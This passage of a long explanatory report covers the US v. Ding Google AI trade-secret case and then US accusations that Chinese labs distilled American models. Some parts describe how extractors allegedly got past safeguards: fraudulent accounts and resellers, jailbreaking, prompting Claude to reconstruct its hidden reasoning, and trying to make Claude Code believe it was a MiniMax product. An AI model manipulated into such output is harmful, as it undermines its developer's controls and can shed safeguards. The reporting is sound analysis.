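In June 2025, Judge Chhabria said it "seems dubious" that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself, according to Law360's case page, *USA v. Ding* (2024). He still let the espionage counts go to trial. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the charges describe a crime, not whether the prosecution has proved them.

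At the trial in January 2026, the defense disputed the value of the documents and Ding's intentions. In opening arguments, his lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jury that being a bad employee is not a crime, and the defense argued that prosecutors and Google were trying to turn the company's staff rules into criminal law (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). In closing, another of his lawyers, Grant Fondo, said that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. He told jurors that the government was asking them to speculate (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026).

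On January 29, the day after closing arguments, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. The claim that he never used the files could not on its own have cleared him of the theft counts, because the law punishes taking a secret with intent to use it for someone else's economic benefit, even if the thief never uses it.

### Why the judge threw out the espionage counts

Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to overturn the whole verdict. In June he refused to acquit Ding or order a new trial, but said he would rule later on whether the government had proved that Ding intended to benefit China (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

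Chhabria's concern was when Ding formed the intent. To commit theft with a particular intent, a person must have that intent when he steals. Someone who takes a colleague's laptop to sell it, and months later decides to give it to a foreign embassy, did not steal it for the embassy. At the June hearing, Chhabria said it was "very hard" to conclude from what Ding did in September or October 2023 that he already had the intent that April.

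In one of the prosecution's two answers, Casey Boome argued that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had conceived the plan as early as May 2022, when the uploads began. On this view, he always meant to make his company succeed by working with Chinese state bodies, and the documents from late 2023 only revealed that plan. This is possible, since people often write down plans long after making them. But it required Ding to have planned a partnership between the Chinese government and Zhisuan many months before he founded the company, and before Rongshu's emails about the job came in June 2022.

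Another prosecutor, Molly Priedeman, relied on the download of December 2023. By then Ding had applied or was about to apply to the Shanghai program, and Zhisuan was planning to sell to government agencies. If the download was part of the same crime as the uploads, the intent and the act coincided. Priedeman called the download and the uploads different means of committing one crime, with the same secrets and the same goal.

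Chhabria was not convinced that a theft completed in April could continue in December. He also told prosecutors that they had never argued to the jury that the download was itself a theft of trade secrets. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed this with a few sentences at trial but could not change their case afterward.

On August 20, 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the central part of the ruling. Chhabria wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were connected to the government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in it. According to the ruling, the evidence suggested only that by the last months of 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

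The timing is the stronger reason for the acquittal. The distinction between making money from a government and benefiting it is harder to defend, because a seller can do both. If Ding had sold a state agency a computing system based on Google's designs, he would have profited and the agency would have had a better system. The law also covers a thief who merely knows that a foreign government will benefit. But Ding had not sold the Chinese government anything, and hoping to win state customers someday is very different from knowing that a theft will help them.

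Ding's lack of progress also counted in his favor. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government. A startup that had built nothing is weaker evidence of a plan to help a state than a working business with state customers would be.

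Prosecutors had stronger evidence in an older case. In 2014 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Walter Liew, a California businessman, of economic espionage over DuPont's secret process for making a white pigment. Liew had contracts worth more than $20 million with companies belonging to Pangang Group, which the Chinese state owns, so prosecutors could point to both a buyer and the money it paid. But they never convicted Pangang, and the Justice Department permanently dropped its charges against the company in July 2026, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) describes.

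An acquittal for lack of evidence does not prove that Ding never wanted to help the Chinese government. Prosecutors might have done better by charging the December download as a separate theft, but they would still have had to prove that Ding meant it to benefit the Chinese government.

### The sentence and the appeal

Ding's sentence depended more on the federal sentencing guidelines than on the maximum for each theft count. For theft, the guidelines are based largely on the financial loss the thief caused or intended.

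The defense asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. It argued that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors could not show Ding had intended any loss, so the recommended range would be zero to six months in prison. Prosecutors relied on the loss he had allegedly intended. In reply, the defense cited Chhabria's finding that Ding had never built a product from the documents and seemed unable to get his startup going, as MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports.

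On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Chhabria apparently did not accept that Ding had intended a large loss, but Rosen (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, writes in *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* that the judge considered the range of zero to six months too low for what Ding had done. The one-day difference may matter to Ding, who is a Chinese citizen, because US immigration law treats a theft offense with a sentence of at least a year as an aggravated felony, which usually leads to deportation.

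Chhabria also ordered two years of supervised release and restitution of nearly $190,000. Restitution can include a victim's costs of helping investigators, so the order does not show that Google lost business. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reports $25,000, so one figure probably has a missing or extra zero. Miller's figure may be more reliable because it comes from a specialist legal news service, but confirming the amount would require the written judgment.

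Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government also had the right to appeal the acquittal. Because the jury had convicted him, an appeals court could restore the guilty verdicts without a second trial.

### The October 2026 sanctions

On October 19, 2026, about two months after the acquittal, the State Department announced sanctions on five Chinese entities over the theft: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two of MiraclePlus's investment funds, and a partnership that one of the funds owned. It did not sanction Rongshu, which had tried to hire Ding.

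The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023 and requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions on the five entities are fairly mild. They bar Americans from investing in the entities or buying significant amounts of their stock or bonds, but do not freeze the entities' assets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) adds that the government allowed some transactions to wind down existing dealings until January 19, 2027. The investment ban matters most to MiraclePlus, an investment firm that might want American money, and less to Zhisuan, a startup whose founder was headed to prison.

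The government could impose these sanctions without proving what it had failed to prove in court, because the law covers private firms as well as state bodies and does not require a trial. The theft convictions still stood, so the department had a sound basis for saying that Zhisuan's founder had committed theft.

The public case against MiraclePlus is weaker. The State Department said that Ding claimed experience with Google's internal technology when he applied to the incubator, and that he promoted Zhisuan's ability to copy Google's infrastructure for use in China. MiraclePlus then gave Zhisuan early funding in exchange for a stake, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). Such a pitch gives an investor reason to ask where the technology comes from, but many founders advertise what they learned at a famous employer. The pitch does not show that MiraclePlus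 knew about the copied files or received any of them. If Ding never used the files, it is also unclear how the incubator benefited from their theft, unless the promise of Google's technology made Zhisuan worth investing in.

The same law was first used in February 2026, in a case involving Russia where an employee had also stolen his employer's secrets. Peter Williams, an Australian working for an American defense contractor, stole eight of its tools for exploiting unknown software flaws. *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) explains why the State Department sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian broker that openly advertises such tools to customers including the Russian government. The connection was clearer in this case because a broker in stolen tools is much closer to the theft than an incubator that invests in the thief's company.

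China's commerce ministry objected to the October sanctions, saying they "severely" harm the legitimate rights and interests of Chinese businesses (Tang, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*).

### What officials said and what they proved

The Justice Department announced the first charges in a 2024 press release, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, alleging that Ding had taken Google's technology while secretly working for two technology companies in China. A jury later convicted him of theft, and the judge upheld the convictions. The evidence included his undisclosed work with Rongshu and Zhisuan.

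In January, after the verdict, Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government" and that this was the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. The acquittal later removed that conviction. Even before then, "on behalf of" overstated the verdict, because the jury did not have to find that Ding was acting for a government.

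The Justice Department also said the evidence showed that Ding intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and working on custom chips. This was closer to what the law requires, but Chhabria found the evidence insufficient. John Eisenberg, the department's head of national security, used a vaguer phrase, "PRC government-aligned ventures", which could describe a private startup that quotes national AI policy to investors and many other Chinese technology companies.

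Some officials' claims do not depend on the espionage counts. Eisenberg called the theft a calculated breach of trust, and the Notes app, the false statement and the badge scans support that description. His claim that Ding had put American technological leadership at risk is harder to assess. A rival with enough money and engineers might have learned a lot from the files, but Ding's company built nothing with them, and the FBI searched his home the day before his flight to Beijing. No public evidence shows that the files reached anyone in China, although Ding could still have shared what he remembered.

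Some later coverage of the case did not reflect the ruling. Two months after Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage, China Money Network described him as convicted of it in a story republished from the Chinese service of Voice of America, which the US government funds. The jury did convict him in January, but the story did not mention that the conviction no longer stood. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* described the outcome more accurately, saying that the government "proved a theft and did not prove a state".

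### Comparable cases without China

Engineers also take secrets from one American company to another. In the best-known case, Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer in Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of files before leaving in January 2016 to found a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought a few months later. In 2019 federal prosecutors charged him with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one count, for taking a document that tracked the project's progress, and admitted he had meant to use it to benefit himself and Uber.

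In August 2020 Judge William Alsup, of the same federal court that later tried Ding, sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for 27. Alsup called the theft the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen. Levandowski also had to pay a $95,000 fine and about $757,000 in restitution. Alsup let him delay prison until the pandemic eased, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

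Levandowski received six months more than Ding, although he pleaded guilty to a single count and Ding was convicted of seven at trial. One likely reason is that Levandowski took the files to a business that a large competitor soon bought, while Ding's company achieved very little. Judges also sentence differently. The comparison suggests that a connection to China does not automatically bring a longer sentence for theft. The connection did increase what Ding risked before the acquittal, since the espionage counts alone carried a combined maximum of 105 years. Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over another country, Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports.

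Sentences in other trade-secret cases vary just as widely. Chenguang Gong, a former engineer at a California company, received 46 months in prison and a $100,000 fine for stealing technology that detects missile launches and helps fighter planes evade missiles, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. An Israeli citizen working in Arizona was sentenced to time served for conspiring to steal semiconductor design data, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. The technology Gong stole had direct military uses, which helps explain his much longer sentence.

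The dispute between Elon Musk's xAI and OpenAI involves frontier AI models more directly. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI stock. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. In September xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that it was hiring xAI's employees to obtain source code and other secrets. OpenAI denied this.

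In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI but allowed xAI to file a new version. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did but had not adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI. By then no jury had heard the claims against Li or OpenAI, so they remained allegations.

xAI faced a problem similar to the one in Ding's prosecution. Evidence that an employee copied files before joining a competitor does not show that the competitor asked for the files, received them or used them. Evidence that Ding hoped to win business from the Chinese government likewise did not show that he had stolen Google's secrets to benefit it. The legal tests are different, since xAI brought a civil suit and needed to connect OpenAI to the alleged theft, while prosecutors had to prove only what was in Ding's mind. But the material that xAI says it lost is, if anything, closer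 to a frontier lab's most valuable secrets than the chip and network designs that Ding took from Google.

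## Distillation: how it works and what the accusations against DeepSeek and others show

Ding copied confidential files from Google. A company that distills a rival's model trains its own model on answers that the rival sells to customers, and it may never see a confidential file. US officials and AI companies still describe distillation as a major way for China to take American AI. The evidence that several Chinese labs collected answers from American models against the owners' rules is fairly strong, but the evidence that those answers explain most of the labs' progress is much weaker.

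### From prompts to a trained student

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a well-known version in 2015, in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible output. If a sentence begins "The cat sat on the", a language model might give "mat" a probability of 60%, "floor" 15%, and thousands of other words tiny probabilities. A student trained on all these probabilities learns more than one trained only on the word "mat".

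Customers of a commercial model usually see only the text it generates. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open American model Olmo 3, therefore argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most of what people now call distillation is training on synthetic data, or text generated by another model.

The developer first chooses prompts that exercise the skill the student model lacks, such as debugging a program or answering a legal question. Choosing them can be harder than getting the answers. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says such a collection usually has around a million prompts.

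The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher and saves its answers. For difficult problems, it also wants the teacher's written-out reasoning, because a bare answer gives the student little to imitate. OpenAI and Google hide this reasoning from customers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got around this by showing Claude a finished answer and asking it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write it out step by step. The result may not match how Claude first reached the answer, but a student can still learn from it if the steps are sound.

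Next, the developer throws out wrong, repetitive or badly written answers. A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), gives an example from a November 2024 paper. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train a version of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

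Finally, the student trains on the examples by predicting the teacher's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. The penalty is about 0.1 if *p* is 90% and about 4.6 if *p* is 1%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty, just as it would with text written by people.

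A developer can also use the teacher as a grader. The student writes its own answers rather than copying the teacher's, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Anthropic said that DeepSeek used Claude this way. Lambert doubts that this adds much, because grading by a model is unreliable and the strongest models are too expensive to use as graders at scale.

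### What a student can and cannot learn

Developers build a modern model in stages. Pretraining on trillions of tokens of text gives it general knowledge. Fine-tuning on selected examples then shows it how to answer, and reinforcement learning improves its performance on problems it attempts itself. Distilled answers are most useful in the fine-tuning stage.

Answers from a stronger model are particularly useful in a field where the student model almost never succeeds. Reinforcement learning rewards successes, so such a model has little to learn from. A few thousand good examples can raise its success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work. Lambert gives the example of a benchmark of research-level physics problems on which American labs were far ahead. A Chinese lab could use a frontier model's answers to get started on such problems, then do the rest of the training itself.

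The student model also reproduces some of the teacher's habits. Some Chinese models have identified themselves to users as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's outputs. This is reasonable evidence that a model was trained on text Claude generated, but not that its developer opened false accounts to get it, because such text is now common on the internet.

Distillation teaches a student model only what the prompts cover. A lab still needs computing power for reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate its own attempts at problems. According to Interconnects, generating these attempts takes most of the computing power in that stage, and another model's answers cannot replace them. The lab also has to write the problems and build the software that checks the solutions.

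Even the best choice of teacher is hard to predict. Lambert reports that researchers who published their full training methods often found that a smaller, less famous model taught better than the strongest one, and some teachers unexpectedly made the student worse. A student can also surpass its teacher if its later training is good enough. Interconnects mentions a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well.

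### OpenAI against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and many people believed it had cost about $6 million to make. Later that month, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. According to Interconnects, the accusation was that DeepSeek had tricked OpenAI's system into revealing the reasoning that o1 normally hides.

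OpenAI did not publish its evidence. The timing is consistent with the accusation, because OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1 came out. But the fact that a company could have copied a model is weak evidence that it did.

DeepSeek replied to part of the accusation in September 2025, when the journal Nature published the company's paper on R1 along with the reviewers' questions. DeepSeek said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model, V3, had trained on web pages that included text written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

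The same paper describes R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first giving it worked examples of reasoning. It learned to reason well, although its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. That result weakens the case that DeepSeek needed o1's reasoning to build R1, but it doesn't settle whether DeepSeek used some anyway, because R1 itself did start from worked examples.

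OpenAI repeated the accusation on February 12, 2026, in a memo to the House select committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, as Taipei Times (2026) reported from a Bloomberg story, and said DeepSeek was using their models' answers to train R1's successor. Defense One (2026) quotes a more cautious passage, in which OpenAI said it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts" to distill its models through new, disguised methods. Attempts in 2026 are weak evidence of how DeepSeek made R1 more than a year earlier.

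### Anthropic's count

In a much more detailed report on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude more than 16 million prompts and collect its answers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used services that resell access.

Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens, so the total number of tokens has to be estimated. The table below uses 2,000 tokens per exchange for the low estimate and Interconnects' assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 for the high one. The higher figures are more realistic for programming agents, which read files and work through many steps.

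| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | Tokens at 2,000 per exchange | Tokens at 10,000–25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.9% | 0.3 billion | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 20.5% | 6.8 billion | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 78.5% | 26 billion | 130–325 billion |

DeepSeek, by far the most famous of the three companies, had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude. It says it pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimates for the number of tokens in its exchanges with Claude range from about 0.002% to 0.03% of that total.

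That comparison may understate the importance of the exchanges, because a small amount of data can matter a great deal late in training. In its R1 paper, for example, DeepSeek describes using R1 to produce about 800,000 samples and training smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them, with no reinforcement learning afterward. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), solved 72.6% of the problems in a well-known mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained the same base model by large-scale reinforcement learning alone, and that version solved 47%.

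DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude equal about a fifth of the 800,000 examples used in that experiment, so the size of the pretraining data isn't enough reason to dismiss them. But the student models in the experiment were much smaller than DeepSeek's main models, and they learned from a carefully prepared collection. The exchanges served several unrelated purposes, including grading and finding inoffensive ways to answer politically sensitive questions. Interconnects expected the exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next large model and guessed that a small team was running experiments.

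Even on the low assumption, MiniMax's exchanges contain more tokens than Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, which had about 20 billion. Interconnects concluded that the amounts for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's later training, though it did not consider distillation crucial to these labs' abilities.

Anthropic's evidence about who sent the prompts was different for each company:

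- It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the technical information sent along with each prompt. The accounts also shared payment methods and sent prompts in a coordinated pattern.
- Metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- MiniMax's activity fit its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

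This is good evidence if Anthropic described it accurately. A reseller's ordinary customers would be unlikely to share a payment method and ask Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. The report does not include the underlying logs, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's reading of them. The number of exchanges attributed to each lab is less certain than the labs' identities, because Anthropic said that one reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

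The true totals could also be higher, because Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own model. Google reported a separate campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini that month, according to Lawfare. Nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how many answers they collected or how many they kept after filtering.

### The White House and Kimi K3

In the White House memo of April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, described campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The memo named no companies. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that the State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named.

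The government may have had its own intelligence, or it may have relied mostly on what the American companies told it. If it relied on the companies, the White House accusation added authority to Anthropic's claims but little new evidence. The Just Security article supports sanctions on the Chinese labs but acknowledges that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the targeted companies.

Kratsios made fairly modest claims about the results. The Signal's *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026) reports that he conceded distilled models do not fully match the originals, but said they let foreign companies make comparable products for much less money. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also warned distillation can remove a model's safeguards.

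In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model that scored close to the best American ones on popular benchmarks. Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. Hours later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. The South China Morning Post's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that several researchers saw no evidence for Kratsios's accusation. About ten weeks after Brockman's interview, on September 30, OpenAI itself accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation to improve its models, according to a brief report, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

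The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 was much weaker at cybersecurity and mathematics than its benchmark scores suggested, and that both gaps could point to distillation. American models often refuse hacking tasks, so a model trained on their answers would have few examples to learn from, which could plausibly explain the cybersecurity gap. But refusals can't explain the mathematics gap, because American models don't refuse mathematics problems. A lab with too few chips for extensive reinforcement learning might produce a model with both weaknesses without having distilled anything.

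The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude was "clearly part of the story" but "nothing close to the whole story". He attributed many of K3's gains to its size of 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model so far. Moonshot also credited new designs and better training methods, which it said made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into ability.

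### The joint advisory of September 2026

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on September 8, is the US government's most detailed public accusation. The agencies accuse Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had already accused. They allege that the six together have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

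The agencies alleged that the companies avoided detection by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations", sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switching automatically to another route when a provider blocked them. MiniMax allegedly also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

According to the agencies, all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it. In the documents that Reuters reviewed, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper but does not tell companies to distill American models.

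The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is weak. A lab might send millions of queries even if the answers help only a little, because they are cheap. Mowshowitz wrote that Moonshot would distill even for a small benefit. To show that distillation is the core, the agencies would need evidence of how the companies' models perform without it, or at least of how much of the companies' important training data came from American models.

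The agencies also wrote in the advisory that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 existed.

| American model on the list | Public release | First V3 or R1 version released afterward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3, December 2024 |
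| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Updated V3, March 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Nano" (presumably GPT-4.1 nano) | April 2025 | Updated R1, May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | Updated R1, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | Updated R1, May 28, 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
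| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini", which could refer to a model from July 2024 or one from April 2025. Therefore, at most three of the 12 models could have helped train the original R1.

The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept the names V3 and R1 for updates throughout 2025. Most of the list would then be possible, but some of it is implausible because DeepSeek would have had six days to use Claude Sonnet 4 in its May update and about two weeks to use GPT-5 in V3.1. V3.2 fits better because it came out after every model on the list. But Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared after mid-2025, so the agencies' stated period is wrong for these three whichever version they meant. The agencies also mentioned R1's release in early 2025, which suggests that they meant the original.

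The simplest explanation is that someone combined evidence from several campaigns and described it carelessly. The mistake doesn't make the whole accusation false, since DeepSeek could well have distilled these models in 2025 for its later versions. But the mistake matters for the most famous claim, that DeepSeek built the original R1 by copying OpenAI, because the obvious teacher model for a reasoning model in late 2024 was o1, which is not on the list.

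The entry for Moonshot also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models the company allegedly distilled. OpenAI released that model's weights for anyone to download, so Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without false accounts.

The agencies and Lambert also disagree about Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's newest models. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect. The agencies may have seen records that he hasn't, but he knows how long each stage of training takes. Both could be right if Moonshot added Fable 5's answers near the end of training and the answers made little difference.

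The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The figure is misleading as a total, but mainly because it covers only V3's official training and not the earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek explained in its report on the model. The distilled data probably cost little by comparison. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for output from its Sonnet models in 2025. At that price, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost about $4,500 on the low assumption and $56,000 on the highest. Producing equally good data without a teacher model could have cost far more, and this saving is the main advantage of distillation.

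### China's response

Chinese officials have mostly defended distillation rather than answered the detailed allegations. The Chinese embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. The day after the September advisory, a commerce ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless. The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, and that Washington was applying a double standard, according to Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

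Distillation is as common as the ministry says, but this defense doesn't address the American complaint, which is about false accounts, resellers and broken terms of use. Chinese officials were less dismissive in private talks in Chengdu in July. They told American officials they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters, but they made no concrete commitments.

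Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that some Chinese researchers openly described distilling American models. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, describes using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters. These papers are firmer evidence than an accusation because they are the researchers' own accounts of their work. They establish that distillation from American models is ordinary practice in China, at least for smaller models, but not that the strongest Chinese models depend on it.

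### How much distillation explains

A US official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and the Reuters report includes no measurements to show which view is right.

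In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026), Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, gives the most detailed technical argument that distillation has a small effect. Millidge argues that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, while the large gains come from reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. In that stage the model learns from its own attempts, so losing access to Claude or GPT would not interrupt the training.

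A lab without a teacher model could also create the starting point itself by having its own model try each problem many times and training it on the correct solutions. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. Or the lab could pay people to write solutions. American labs already spend billions of dollars on this, and Millidge sees no reason why China's many experts couldn't do the same work. He thinks Chinese labs use models instead because models are cheaper and faster.

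Millidge says that Zyphra also distills other models, so he has some interest in defending the practice. His argument's main weakness is that both substitutes are expensive. Running 100 attempts for every solution takes chips, which American export controls are meant to keep scarce in China. Interconnects describes buying answers from an American model as a shortcut to more computing power that is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Losing that shortcut would therefore hurt a Chinese lab more than an American lab with plenty of chips.

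Lambert's later post adds that distillation is becoming less important. When most of a model's improvement after pretraining came from fine-tuning, good answers from a teacher model helped a lot. Labs now put much more effort into reinforcement learning, and they can get starting examples from strong open models without using Claude or GPT. This judgment is based on published research, and a Chinese lab could have found better, unpublished uses for distillation.

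The effect probably also differs by company. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies with their own data sources. In Anthropic's figures, MiniMax had almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek. Yet the advisory applies the word "core" to all six companies, from Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, to startups such as StepFun.

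The American official's claim is easier to defend than the advisory's because it concerns only the change in the gap. Mowshowitz estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier in January 2025 and that K3 was about six months behind in July 2026. If those estimates are right, distillation need only account for just over one of the two months gained to be the main reason the gap narrowed. But Chinese labs were allegedly distilling American models at the start of this period too, so distillation could have narrowed the gap only if its benefit grew. Measuring that growth would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers, and no one has published such a test for any of the six companies' leading models.

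## Whether distillation counts as theft

Distillation would not necessarily be theft even if it explained all of the Chinese labs' progress. Companies can legally learn a great deal from a competitor's product, and no court appears to have decided whether that includes training a model on another model's answers. Under current US law, collecting ordinary answers is probably not trade-secret theft, even on a huge scale, though a company that lies to get them may be breaking other laws. The case for theft is strongest against a company that extracts a model's hidden reasoning.

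### What the secret would be

The argument for calling distillation theft is roughly that the distiller takes a valuable secret by improper means. A frontier lab spends billions of dollars developing a model, whose abilities are valuable because rivals lack them. The lab keeps the weights on its own servers, sells only the model's answers, and forbids customers to train competing models on them. The distiller lies to get past these restrictions and ends up with a model that can do many of the same things.

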